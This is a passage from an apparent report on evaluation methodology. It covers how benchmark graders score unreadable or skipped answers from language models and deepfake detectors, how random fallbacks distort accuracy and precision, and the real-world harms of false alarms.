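Developers can also adapt the system to the error rate a user will accept. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models to answer as many questions as possible at that rate. Its reward compares confidence scores across a set of questions, instead of pushing each score towards 0 or 1. Another reward encourages finely graded scores. Models otherwise tend to use a few round values, and a user can't set a precise threshold if half the answers share the same score.

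## How much the scoring rule changes results, and whether skipped inputs are harder

The rule for scoring missing answers can change a system's accuracy by at most the share of inputs it skipped. If a model gives a readable answer to 99 questions out of 100, its score changes by at most one percentage point, whether the grader ignores the remaining question, marks it wrong or picks an answer at random. The rule matters a lot only when a system often fails to answer, though some systems do fail very often.

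### The same replies under different graders

To measure the effect directly, Hasan and Lwowski ran five open models, each small enough for a single 16 GB graphics card, on the eight benchmarks in their audit and stored every reply. They then scored the replies twice, once with each benchmark's published code and once with only the fallback changed. Since the replies were identical, any difference in scores had to come from the grader.

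Six of the eight graders assign a made-up answer when they can't find one in a model's reply. For each benchmark, the table shows the largest gain that any of the five models got from this benchmark's rule, compared with marking unreadable replies wrong, and how many of that model's replies were unreadable.

| Benchmark | If no answer is readable | Largest gain (points) | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
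| MMAD | Option with the closest spelling | 22.0 | 37% |
| OmniMedVQA | Option with the closest spelling | 8.3 | 39% |
| PMC-VQA | Option with the closest spelling | 9.7 | 61% |
| MMMU | Random option | 8.7 | 21% |
| ScienceQA | Random option | 30.3 | 84% |
| POPE | "Yes" | 2.5 | 5% |
| MathVista | A language model looks for the answer first, then closest spelling | 1.7 | 4% |
| MathVision | Marked wrong | 0 | 69% |

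On MMAD, a test about industrial parts, Pixtral-12B scores 65.6% under the official rule and 44.4% if unreadable replies count as wrong. Llama-3.2-11B scores 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models gave a clear letter every time, so their scores didn't change. The prompt told every model to answer with the letter, but Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." When replies could be four times as long, the official rule still raised the two models' scores by 18.3 and 17.1 points, so cut-off replies explain only a small part of the difference.

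A fair coin would have added about 15 points to Pixtral's score on MMAD, but the closest-spelling rule added 21. The rule was right on about 72% of the replies it filled in because it tends to pick "Yes", which is the more common correct answer. On PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions with about four options each, the same kind of rule was right on only about 16% of Pixtral's unreadable replies, worse than picking at random. A closest-spelling rule can therefore do better or worse than chance, depending on how the options are worded.

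PMC-VQA's grader also mishandles replies it can parse. It runs the spelling comparison on every reply, and the result can override a letter the parser has already found. On 153 of 600 questions, this replaced a right answer from Llama with a wrong one. Overrides lowered Llama's score by a net 21 points, while the fallback raised it by only 2.

### Two spellings on ScienceQA

The largest effect in the audit came from brackets around the answer letter. ScienceQA's grader accepts only the wording "The answer is X.", but Llama mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." The grader could not parse 507 of Llama's replies, 460 of which used the bracketed form, and assigned each of the 507 a random option. Llama scored 44.8% under this rule.

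The same replies scored 74.3% when Hasan and Lwowski accepted both spellings and marked the remaining unreadable replies wrong, and about 80% when they kept the random fallback for those remaining replies. Accepting the brackets moved Llama from last to fourth among the five models.

The random-guessing fallback also made the fault look smaller than it was. It supplied 30.3 of the original 44.8 points, so Llama would have scored about 14.5% without it. The brackets lowered Llama's score by roughly 60 points, and guessing restored half of them, mostly regardless of which questions Llama had got right. Llama's selective accuracy was above 90%, because nearly all of the few replies that the grader could read were correct. A reader who saw only one of these scores could have judged Llama excellent, mediocre or very poor at school science, depending on which score it was.

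### No rule recovers what the model said

Marking unreadable replies wrong, as MathVision does, stops them from earning points by luck, but it also discards answers that a person could read. More than half of every model's replies to MathVision were unreadable, and none of them earned a point. When people read 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies, they found the right answer in 17% of them, while the official rule had marked 72% correct.

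The grader can also ignore the reply and take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. But models can favor one letter. On OmniMedVQA, Llama's most probable letter was "A" for 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was right for only 29% of them. Llama scored 40.3% with this method and 56.5% with the closest-spelling rule.

Reading the replies more carefully worked best. MathVista first has a language model look for the answer, then falls back on matching by spelling if that fails. The fallback added 0.9 points on average, but would have added about 10 without the first step.

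Evaluations that use the same toolkit can still apply different scoring rules. VLMEvalKit, the software behind the OpenVLM leaderboard, picks a random option when repeated attempts to extract an answer fail, but in parse-only mode it enters a fixed placeholder. Hasan and Lwowski point out that both defaults are kinds of fallback they also found in individual benchmarks.

The audit did not find that fallbacks reliably change which model ranks first. On MMMU, a different model came first when unreadable replies counted as wrong, but a difference that small could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.58). Fallbacks have a much clearer effect on the scores, which matters to anyone comparing scores from two papers or deciding whether a model is good enough to inspect parts.

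A model that never triggers the fallback can still get a misleading score. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave a readable letter for every MMAD question, but it also repeated the list of options while reasoning before its answer. MMAD comes with thirteen versions of its scoring script. The model scores 78.4% under the eleven that take the last letter in the reply and 68.9% under the two that take the first.

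### Unreadable replies from text-only models

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in 36 open language models on 15 benchmarks. The researchers asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and counted the replies in which a pattern search found no answer. They also had a larger model judge whether each reply was correct, including replies in which the search found no answer. Its judgements agreed with people's on 97.5% of 3,212 replies.

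For MMLU-Pro, the table compares what a random fallback would add with what the pattern search lost. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a random pick is right about a tenth of the time. The third column is calculated from the second.

| Model | Unreadable replies | Points a random fallback would add | Points of right answers in the unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 97.8% | 9.8 | 11.6 |
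| Llama-3 3B | 47.4% | 4.7 | 14.0 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 17.4% | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.1% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 6.0% | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(The true additions would be slightly larger because some questions have fewer than ten options. MMLU-Pro's own grader looks for different wordings, so its failure rates would differ too.)

Llama-3 3B would gain 4.7 points if guesses replaced its unreadable replies, enough to move it past a close competitor that follows the format. But those replies contained right answers worth 14 points, about three times as much, and most of the correct guesses would fall on questions that the model had got wrong.

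A random fallback compensates poorly for the points lost to the pattern search. OLMo-3 32B and Llama-3 8B had almost the same share of unreadable replies, so the fallback would raise their scores by almost the same amount. But the pattern search had lowered OLMo's score by 9.5 points and Llama's by only 2.

A score can be wrong even when few replies are unreadable, as with the reasoning model on MMAD. Only 4.3% of Qwen-3 32B's replies to MMLU-Pro were unreadable, but the automatic score was 37.7 points too low. Nearly all of this loss came from replies in which the search found something but failed to match it to the answer key. In that case, no fallback runs and coverage still looks fine.

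### Tests where little or much depends on the rule

In some tests the scoring rule hardly matters, because almost every answer has a score. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government pays for. Each model got every question twice, once with the text of the relevant rule and once without it, which makes 7,952 answers. The models had to fill in a form with fixed fields. Only 38 answers have no score, 28 of them because Epstein found that one question had come with an outdated rule.

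Six of the remaining ten were replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Counting the affected answers as wrong in the main test, where models saw the question alone, would lower Claude Fable 5's score of 82.2% by only 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 74.3% by 0.6. No other model's main score would change.

Epstein excluded two models from the results. A provider rejected all 284 calls to Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, so its score would have been based on a biased subset of the questions.

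By contrast, the scoring rule changes results a lot on the video benchmark *CodingVBench*. Its automatic colour scorer often fails to find the object whose colour it should check, and then gives no score. If unscored clips count as zero, the average for Claude Opus 5.5, which makes videos by writing code, falls from 89.3 to 75.4. The average for MiniMax-H3, which generates the pixels directly, falls from 75.5 to 58.1, because the scorer gave a score to only 327 of its 425 clips. Opus's lead grows from about 14 points to about 17.

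There are also videos that a system never delivered, usually because its code didn't run. Here the rule changes the ranking. These are the total scores across the benchmark's 944 prompts:

| System | Missing videos left out | Missing videos count as zero | Videos missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.36 | 77.25 | 391 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 83.23 | 77.21 | 334 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.82 | 78.62 | 127 |
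| MiniMax-H3 | 80.51 | 80.51 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.00 | 75.66 | 131 |

MiniMax-H3 rises from fourth in the first column to first in the second. GPT-6 Astra drops from first to third, although it delivered all but about 6% of its 6,220 videos. Giving a zero for an undelivered video seems fairer than giving one for an unscored clip, since a user who asked for a video got nothing.

### Scores below chance

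Guessing on a four-option test gives a score of about 25%. If a model scores 15%, either it is systematically choosing wrong answers or something in the test is broken, and the test is usually the first thing to check.

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, found a fault in their scoring script because some scores were below chance. Three of the methods they compared for combining several language models' answers scored below 25% on four-option questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. The script took the last capital letter in each reply as the answer, which works for "The answer is C." but not for a long justification with other capital letters at the end. They call a score below chance a "useful tripwire" and recommend it as a standard check.

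A random fallback disables this check for one common kind of fault, the grader that finds no answer at all. Each unreadable reply then earns the chance score on average, so the total can't be expected to fall below chance as long as the readable answers are better than guesses. Llama's 14.5% on ScienceQA would have set off the alarm, since random picks were right on more than a third of its unreadable replies. Its published-style score of 44.8% looked like that of a weak but working model. (The fallback would not have hidden the fault that Stan and Napoletano found, because their script always found a letter, just not the right one.)

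Even without a fallback, the alarm catches only severe faults. If unreadable replies count as wrong, the score is *c·a*, which falls below 1/K only when coverage is below 1/(K·*a*). For a model that is right on 80% of questions, the grader would have to fail to read more than two thirds of the replies with four options, or more than seven eighths with ten. The 47.4% of replies that Llama-3 3B lost on MMLU-Pro would probably not have triggered the alarm.

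Small shortfalls can also be luck. On 500 four-option questions, a random guesser averages 25% with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so a score of 24% could easily be chance, while 20% would be quite unusual. The rate of unreadable replies is a more sensitive check, and it doesn't depend on the number of options.

### Missing at random

The other question is whether the skipped inputs are like the ones the system answered. If they are, selective accuracy is a good estimate of how the system would have done on all inputs. If the skipped inputs are harder, selective accuracy overestimates it.

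Statisticians call answers *missing at random* when, among inputs with the same observed features, the chance that an answer is missing doesn't depend on what the answer would have been. Suppose a detector often times out on long videos. If the long videos it skipped are no harder than the long videos it finished, the answers are missing at random, and the tester can use the length of each video to correct for the gaps.

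The correction weights accuracy on easy and hard files by each group's share of the test. Detector A in the earlier comparison answered all 600 easy files, getting 95% right, and half of the 400 hard files, getting 75% right. Its selective accuracy was 90%, but hard files were only 25% of the files it answered, compared with 40% of the test. The corrected accuracy is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75% = 87%. Detector A would have scored 87% on the full test if it had been as accurate on the hard files it skipped as on the hard files it answered.

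Answers are *missing not at random* when whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. This would happen if detector A skipped the hard files it would have gotten wrong. Then 87% would still be too high, and weighting by known features could not correct it, because the information needed for the correction is missing too.

A grader can also cause this kind of gap. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether language models that judge many items in one conversation drift towards their earlier verdicts. The first version of the program that read the replies recognised "no" more easily than "yes", so whether it could read an answer depended on the answer. With a version that treated both words alike, the measured effect on the same replies rose from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations.

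### Bounds on the missing part

Without any assumption about why answers are missing, we can still say how much they could matter. Let *u* be the accuracy that the system would have had on the inputs it skipped. Its accuracy on all inputs would then have been

*c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*u*

The value of *u* is unknown but must lie between 0 and 1, so this accuracy has the same bounds as filled accuracy, *c·a* and *c·a* + 1 − *c*, or 72% and 92% for the example detector. The gap between the bounds equals the share of skipped inputs, here 20 points. Testing more files narrows it only if the detector skips a smaller share of them.

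Even with bounds 20 points apart, a buyer can often compare two detectors by answering an easier question. Suppose a second detector answers every file and gets 85% right. The example detector would have beaten it if 0.72 + 0.2*u* is more than 0.85, which requires *u* to be above 65%. So the buyer has to decide whether the skipped files are hard enough to lower the detector's accuracy from 90% on the other files to 65% or less. That is still a guess, but knowing why the detector skipped the files helps a lot.

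A small sample can narrow the bounds a lot. If the developers fix the crash and rerun 50 of the 200 skipped files, chosen at random, and the detector gets 35 right, then *u* is about 70%, give or take 13 points. Accuracy on all 1,000 files is therefore between roughly 83.5% and 88.5%. When software cannot read a language model's replies, people can read a sample of them instead. Hasan and Lwowski estimate that this takes about one person-day per benchmark.

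When the effect under study is small, even a few missing replies can leave it uncertain. In Temkit's experiments, 7.09% of the replies were unreadable, mainly from two of the twelve models. The measured effect was 0.17 standard deviations. It would have been about 0.03 if all the missing verdicts had gone against the effect, and 0.32 if they had all supported it. Both extremes are unlikely, since the missing verdicts would all have to lean the same way, but a reader who sees only the 0.17 can't tell how wide the range is.

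For some out-of-scope inputs, *u* doesn't really exist. A face-based detector, for example, can't produce an answer for a video of a burning flag, so there is no score it would have received. In such cases, the bounds describe what a later fallback could achieve on those files.

### Are the skipped inputs harder?

Skipped inputs are sometimes clearly harder. In the study of silent speakers by Cascone and colleagues, one detector processed 90.7% of video stretches in which the person was speaking but only 76.7% of those in which the person was silent, so it skipped silent stretches two and a half times as often. Because detectors tend to give silent people higher fake scores, this one was skipping more of the genuine video likely to cause false alarms.

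The effect on the average can still be small. Suppose half the stretches are silent, and the false positive rate is 10% on those and 2% on the others (invented figures). The true average is 6%. With the detector's uneven coverage, silent stretches make up 45.8% of what it processed, and the measured rate is about 5.7%. Skipping distorts a score badly only when it is very uneven and the skipped inputs are much harder than the rest.

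Unreadable replies from language models also become more common as tests get harder. In the results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the share for OLMo-3 32B rises steeply from easy to hard tests, both in multiple choice and in mathematics:

| Multiple choice | Unreadable | Mathematics | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.3% | GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.3% |
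| MMLU | 1.6% | MATH (competition problems) | 15.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.4% | AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 80.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1% | AIME 2025 | 83.3% |

The likely reason is that hard questions need more reasoning, and replies were limited to 2,048 tokens (word fragments). A model that reaches the limit before finishing its reasoning never writes "Final answer:". If this also happens within a single test, the questions that drop out are the harder ones.

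But other gaps have little to do with difficulty. On 25.4% of the GSM8K word problems, Llama-3 70B gave replies that the scorer could not read, yet about 95% of those replies were correct. The model could evidently solve these problems but ended its replies in a different format. Excluding those replies would have removed some of its easiest successes.

Stan and Napoletano's comparison of methods includes a similar case, Mixture-of-Agents, which merges the answers of several models into one reply. Even the repaired script found no option in 227 of its 1,500 replies to MMLU questions. A judge model found that 65 of these did name an option, but only in words, such as "the authority to coin money" for the option "Coining money". Crediting them raised the accuracy from 60.5% to 64.0%, so about 52 of the 65 (80%) were right, compared with 71% of the replies that the script could read. The other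 162 named no option, so the replies that the script could not read included both correct answers in unusual words and real failures to answer.

The unscored clips in *CodingVBench* differ between the two systems. People looked at 15 unscored clips from each kind of system and found the requested object in the right colour in all 15 coded videos, but in only 9 of the 15 from MiniMax-H3. If these samples are typical and a correct object scores 100, including the unscored clips would raise the average for Opus 5.5 from 89.3 to about 91 and lower the average for MiniMax-H3 from 75.5 to about 72. Fifteen clips are too few for precise estimates, but enough to doubt that the same correction would suit both systems.

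Whether skipped inputs are harder depends on why they were skipped. A timeout or a reply that runs out of space often points to a difficult input, while an unusual file format or a pair of brackets usually doesn't. Reporting skipped inputs separately by reason, as NIST did with its status codes, would let readers treat the two kinds differently.

### Gaining by skipping

If only answered inputs count, a system can raise its score by skipping those on which it does worse than its average. It can choose which inputs to skip without access to the right answers, using only some sign of difficulty, such as heavy compression or a small face.

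Detector A shows how much there is to gain. It would score 87% if it answered all 1,000 files. By skipping half the hard files it gets 90%, and by skipping all of them it would get 95%. Its number of right answers falls from 870 to 720 and then to 570, while the advertised accuracy goes up each time. (A minimum-coverage rule limits this but doesn't remove the incentive.)

All of this can be done honestly. A developer who notices many errors on small faces may sensibly raise the minimum face size, just as a doctor may refer difficult cases to a specialist. But it is misleading for the developer to then compare the new accuracy with that of a competitor who still accepts small faces.

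A test can also select which outputs it scores. VBench, the scoring suite that *CodingVBench* examines, measures flicker in videos that are supposed to show a still scene. It looks through up to 25 candidate clips per prompt and keeps up to five that are actually still. Only 20 of the first 42 clips from a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 and the 3D library Three.js were still. Its total score was 81.49 when VBench could choose from 25 candidates, but 71.97 when it could use only the first five. A system that used GPT-6 Astra with the same library scored 84.00 both times, so choosing from 25 candidates hid most of the difference between the two systems.

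The best check for selective skipping is how well other systems do on the skipped files. In the earlier comparison, detector B would get about 91% right on the files that both detectors answered, but only about 80% on those that A skipped. This drop suggests that A tends to skip harder files, and the tester can measure it without knowing in advance which files are hard. If B did equally well on both groups, the skipped files would seem no harder than the others, at least for detectors that work like B. A video without a face may be easy for a detector that judges the whole frame, so it helps to check against several systems that use different methods.

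The tester can also break coverage down by features such as file length, compression and whether the person is speaking, and do so separately for real and fake files. Uneven coverage shows which kinds of file to investigate, though it doesn't prove gaming. A more direct test is to submit two copies of the same video, one clean and one heavily compressed. If the detector often answers on the clean copy and declines the compressed one, image quality is driving its decisions about when to answer, and the tester can then check its accuracy on the compressed files it does accept.

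The most informative option is to require a provisional answer for every file the system can process, even when it declines. NIST asked for this kind of response in its 2018 rules. With these answers, the organisers can calculate *u* directly for those files, and they can keep the answers away from users. For files the system cannot process, a provisional answer would only be a guess, so developers should be allowed to leave the field empty.

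## What random answers cost when the system is in use

On a site where nearly all uploads are genuine, a coin flip that labels a skipped file "fake" is nearly always wrong. Coin flips looked fairly harmless on the balanced test of 1,000 files because half of those files were fake. In that test, they raised the example detector's accuracy from 72% to 82%, and 87% of its "fake" verdicts were still correct.

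### One fake in a thousand

Suppose a site receives 100,000 files a day and one in 1,000 is fake. As in the test, the detector processes 80% of the files, catches 81% of the fakes among them and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. The system labels the other 20% of files real or fake by coin flip.

| | Fake files | Real files | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processed | 80 | 79,920 | 65 | 799 |
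| Skipped, coin flip | 20 | 19,980 | 10 | 9,990 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 75 | 10,789 |

Without the coin flips, precision is already low at 7.5% (65 out of 864), so someone who checks the flagged files will find a fake about once in every 13. With the coin flips, which produce more than nine in ten of the flags, precision falls to 0.7%, or one fake in about 145 flagged files.

Bayes' theorem explains the drop. If π is the base rate, the odds that a flagged file is fake are

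π/(1 − π) × (share of fakes flagged)/(share of real files flagged)

On a balanced test the first factor is 1, so precision depends only on the second. When one item in 1,000 is fake, the first factor is 1/999, which is hard to offset even with a good detector.

| Flags from | Second factor | Precision at 50% fake | Precision at 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed files only | 81 | 98.8% | 7.5% |
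| Processed files and coin flips | 6.9 | 87.4% | 0.7% |
| Coin flips only | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to any detector of something rare. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of an imaginary detector of AI-written essays that catches 95% of them and clears 95% of human-written ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% of essays are AI-written, that falls to about 16%.

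*Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of this kind in a working system. The Internal Waves Service searches satellite radar images for large underwater waves and sends its detections to experts for checking. Its classifier had a precision of 79.4% on a balanced test but 19.2% in operation, where about one image in 20 shows such a wave. With the balanced precision and a base rate of 5%, the formula gives about 17%, so the change in base rate is enough to explain the drop.

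The service could reduce its false alarms by raising the score at which it flags an image. Raising this threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut false alarms from 26,472 to 6,193, but the share of waves it caught fell from 96% to 82%. Raising the threshold wouldn't help with coin flips that produce a label, or a score of 0 or 1, because the same number would come up "fake" at any threshold between 0 and 1.

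A better detector doesn't help much either. If the example detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the real files it processed, its precision on all the files it processed would rise from 7.5% to about 45%. Its precision would still be only 0.7% with the coin flips included, because nearly all the false alarms come from files that it never analysed.

Skipping fewer files helps more, but the skip rate has to be very low. A coin flip wrongly flags half of the real files it decides, while the detector wrongly flags one in a hundred. If the detector skips 2% of files, the coin flips produce about as many false alarms as the detector does on the other 98%.

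The example detector is also more careful with real images than some free tools. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested six of them. FaceOnLive, the most accurate of the three AI classifiers, caught 70% of the fakes and cleared 92% of the real images. Its precision was 93%, but 60% of the test images were fake. At one fake in 1,000, the same rates would give a precision below 1%, even if the tool never skipped a file. (The test had only 60 real images for this tool, so its false positive rate is uncertain.)

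The other three tools highlight suspicious areas and leave the verdict to an investigator. With these tools, the investigators cleared only 38% to 70% of the real images. They did worst with InVID & WeVerify, flagging 87% of the fakes but also 62% of the real images. The second factor is therefore 1.4, not far above the 1 that a coin flip would give.

### Other fallbacks on the same files

The site could use a different fallback for the 20,000 files that the detector skips each day.

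| Fallback | True alarms added | False alarms added | Fakes called real | Precision of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 10 | 9,990 | 10 | 0.7% |
| Always "real" | 0 | 0 | 20 | 7.5% |
| Always "fake" | 20 | 19,980 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Score 0.5, flag at 0.5 or more | 20 | 19,980 | 0 | 0.4% |
| Score 0.5, flag above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 7.5% |
| Null prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5% |

Always answering "real" misses all 20 fakes but adds no false alarms. Flipping a coin instead catches 10 of the fakes but wrongly flags 9,990 genuine files, or 999 false alarms for each fake caught. On the files it does process, the detector raises about 12 false alarms for each fake it catches.

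A constant score of 0.5 was the natural fallback when the test metric was log loss. In use, the program clears all 20,000 files if it flags only scores above 0.5, but flags them all if its rule is "0.5 or more".

Ordinary testing is unlikely to show which rule a program uses for ties, because real scores almost never land exactly on the threshold. When Selvarajan and colleagues tested Neural Defend's detector, they classed scores of 0.5 or more as AI-generated and found only one tie among about 1.3 million scores, for an image from WildFake. The detector had computed that score, and the tie made almost no difference to the results, but a fallback score of 0.5 would create 20,000 ties a day.

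Weighting the coin to match the base rate doesn't make it useful. A coin that comes up "fake" once in 1,000 flips would flag about 20 of the skipped files a day, nearly all of them genuine. It would catch a fake about once every 50 days.

Coin flips also treat the same person inconsistently. Someone who uploads ten genuine videos that the detector can't read has a 99.9% chance of at least one false flag, compared with about 10% if the detector can read them. If the site flips again at each upload, a forger with an unreadable file can keep uploading it until it gets through, which takes two attempts on average.

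A null prediction doesn't label any real file as fake or any fake as real. But it leaves 20,000 files unclassified, 20 of them fake, and the site still has to decide whether to publish them.

### What false alarms do to people

One of the best-documented cases of harm from a false alarm began at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, on 20 October 2025. Omnilert, a system that scans the school's camera footage for objects resembling guns, flagged Taki Allen, a student who had been eating crisps while waiting with friends after football practice.

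Staff quickly saw that there was no threat. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety officials had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

Four students sued in November 2026, alleging that officers arrived with guns drawn, made them kneel, and handcuffed and searched them, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The defendants include Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. The month after the incident, Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him.

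Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had not noticed the cancellation. Someone who opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image could easily miss the message. The inspector general also disputed the popular account that the software had simply mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. According to the finding quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the alert was "based on the student's hand movement, including its position and angle". The company had partly blamed the lighting on the bag.

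According to the inspector general, Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district over two years required a call to the police. This implies that fewer than about 4 in 10,000 of the software's original flags required one. According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of alerts were false positives, but Matthews points out that the inspector general's findings don't quite show this, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

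A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved the students elsewhere while officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

Writers also face accusations based on detectors of AI-generated text. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all written without AI. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of them. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Those detectors are now old, and a later study by Jiang and colleagues, with detectors built for one particular exam, found no disadvantage for non-native speakers.

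Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested whether a detector also flags autistic writers more often. They ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from its GPT-2 model. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums about autism and 1.5% of posts from general forums.

Length could have explained part of that gap, since the detector flagged short posts more often and the posts from autism forums were shorter on average. To control for this, Chambers and Kelley kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each one to 300. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the posts from autism forums and 1.2% of the others. After they allowed for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from autism forums.

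The study covers only one old detector, and the forum where somebody posts is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic. Some posts may also have been AI-generated, although the gap appeared in a dataset with many posts from before ChatGPT. Still, a difference of 5 posts in 1,000 would mean many extra accusations if a university checked every essay.

All of these errors came from inputs that the systems did process. Omnilert analysed the image of Allen, and the text detectors analysed the essays and posts. The errors therefore show how much a false flag can hurt someone, but not how often fallbacks cause such harm.

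Skipped inputs do matter for text detectors when a text is too short. Many detectors have a recommended minimum length, such as 1,000 characters for OpenAI's and 300 words for Turnitin's (Chambers and Kelley). Turnitin reported that its detector had a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only on texts below its minimum. A 100-word paragraph is therefore out of scope for these detectors, and they should return a null, much as a face-based detector should for a video without a face.

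If a tool flipped a coin for short texts instead, it would flag half of the human-written ones. The coin has no bias against any group, but groups whose texts fall below the minimum length more often would be falsely flagged more often. The posts from autism forums were shorter on average, so a random fallback could disadvantage autistic writers even if the detector treated everybody equally.

### A default address in Kansas

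One well-documented case of harm from a fallback involved a mapping database, with no AI or random guessing. MaxMind sells data that links internet addresses to places. When its database could narrow an address only to the United States, it returned the coordinates 38.0000, −97.0000, which the NZ Herald reported were the front yard of a farmhouse in Kansas.

More than 600 million internet addresses had this default location. James and Theresa Arnold rented the house there, and police came at all hours looking for runaway children, stolen cars and pornographers, according to their complaint as reported in Courthouse News' *Reporter Rescues Couple From Digital Hell*. Strangers accused them of hacking and identity theft, and somebody left a broken toilet in their driveway. This went on for five years before a journalist discovered the cause, as she describes in Splinter's *Kansas couple who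 live in a 'digital hell' sue mapping company MaxMind*.

MaxMind knew only the country but returned exact coordinates, so police officers who looked up an IP address could not tell this default from a real location. MaxMind later moved the default point to the middle of a lake, where a visit would be pointless. Returning "United States, exact location unknown" would have been clearer.

A random fallback would have spread the visits over many homes, so no family would have suffered nearly as much. But the fault would have been much harder to find, because the journalist found it by noticing how many addresses shared one location. Random verdicts from a deepfake detector would be hard to trace for the same reason. Each wrongly flagged user would see one ordinary-looking mistake, and unless the developer had logged which verdicts were random, nobody could tell the random mistakes from the detector's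 own errors.

### Alarm fatigue

False alarms also make people less likely to act on the true ones. Hospitals call this *alarm fatigue*. In intensive care, patient monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as the heart rate leaves its normal range. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research that found 86% to 99.5% of these alarms are false. Nurses have to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignore alarms or turn them off when they shouldn't.

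The consequences can be fatal. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites a count by the US Food and Drug Administration of 566 patient deaths related to alarms. (That count covers alarm problems in general, so it doesn't say how many of the deaths were due to fatigue.)

There is some evidence that better alarm settings help. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes a study by Bi and colleagues in which nurses received training in managing alarms, including how to set them for each patient. Afterwards, the nurses had less alarm fatigue and there were fewer false alarms. Since the training changed several things, the result doesn't show how much of the drop in fatigue came from having fewer false alarms.

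Without the coin flips, 92.5% of the example detector's flags are false, which is already within the range of false alarm rates for intensive care monitors. The coin flips raise the share to 99.3%, close to the top of that range.

Even reviewers who never got tired would find fewer fakes. Suppose the site's staff can check 1,000 flagged files a day. Without the coin flips, they can check all 864 flagged files and find all 65 fakes among them. With the coin flips, there are 10,864 flagged files, including 10 more fakes, and the staff can check only about 9% of the files. If they pick at random, they find about 7 fakes a day, about 58 fewer than without the coin flips.

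Computer security teams have the same problem with alerts about possible attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, defines an *uninvestigated rate*, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In the example, coin flips raise this rate from zero to 91%. The survey credits Axelsson with showing that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate classifier produces too many false alarms. It also cites measurements from one large operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

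### When it is right to flag every skipped input

Sometimes, as in search and rescue, a miss is so much worse than a false alarm that the system should flag everything it can't read. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that look for missing people in pictures taken below the treetops. If the detector misses the person, rescuers may give that location a low priority and arrive too late. A false alarm may require no more than a second look at a picture.

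Some of Omnilert's critics say it missed a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. Matthews notes that no court has established this. But a company that worried only about cases like Kenwood could make its system raise too few alarms.

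The right choice between flagging and clearing depends on the base rate and the two costs. Flagging an unread file has the lower expected cost when

π > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Here π is the base rate among the skipped files. The table shows the threshold for different costs.

| A miss is as bad as | Flag if the base rate is above |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% |
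| 10 false alarms | 9.1% |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% |
| 999 false alarms | 0.1% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.01% |

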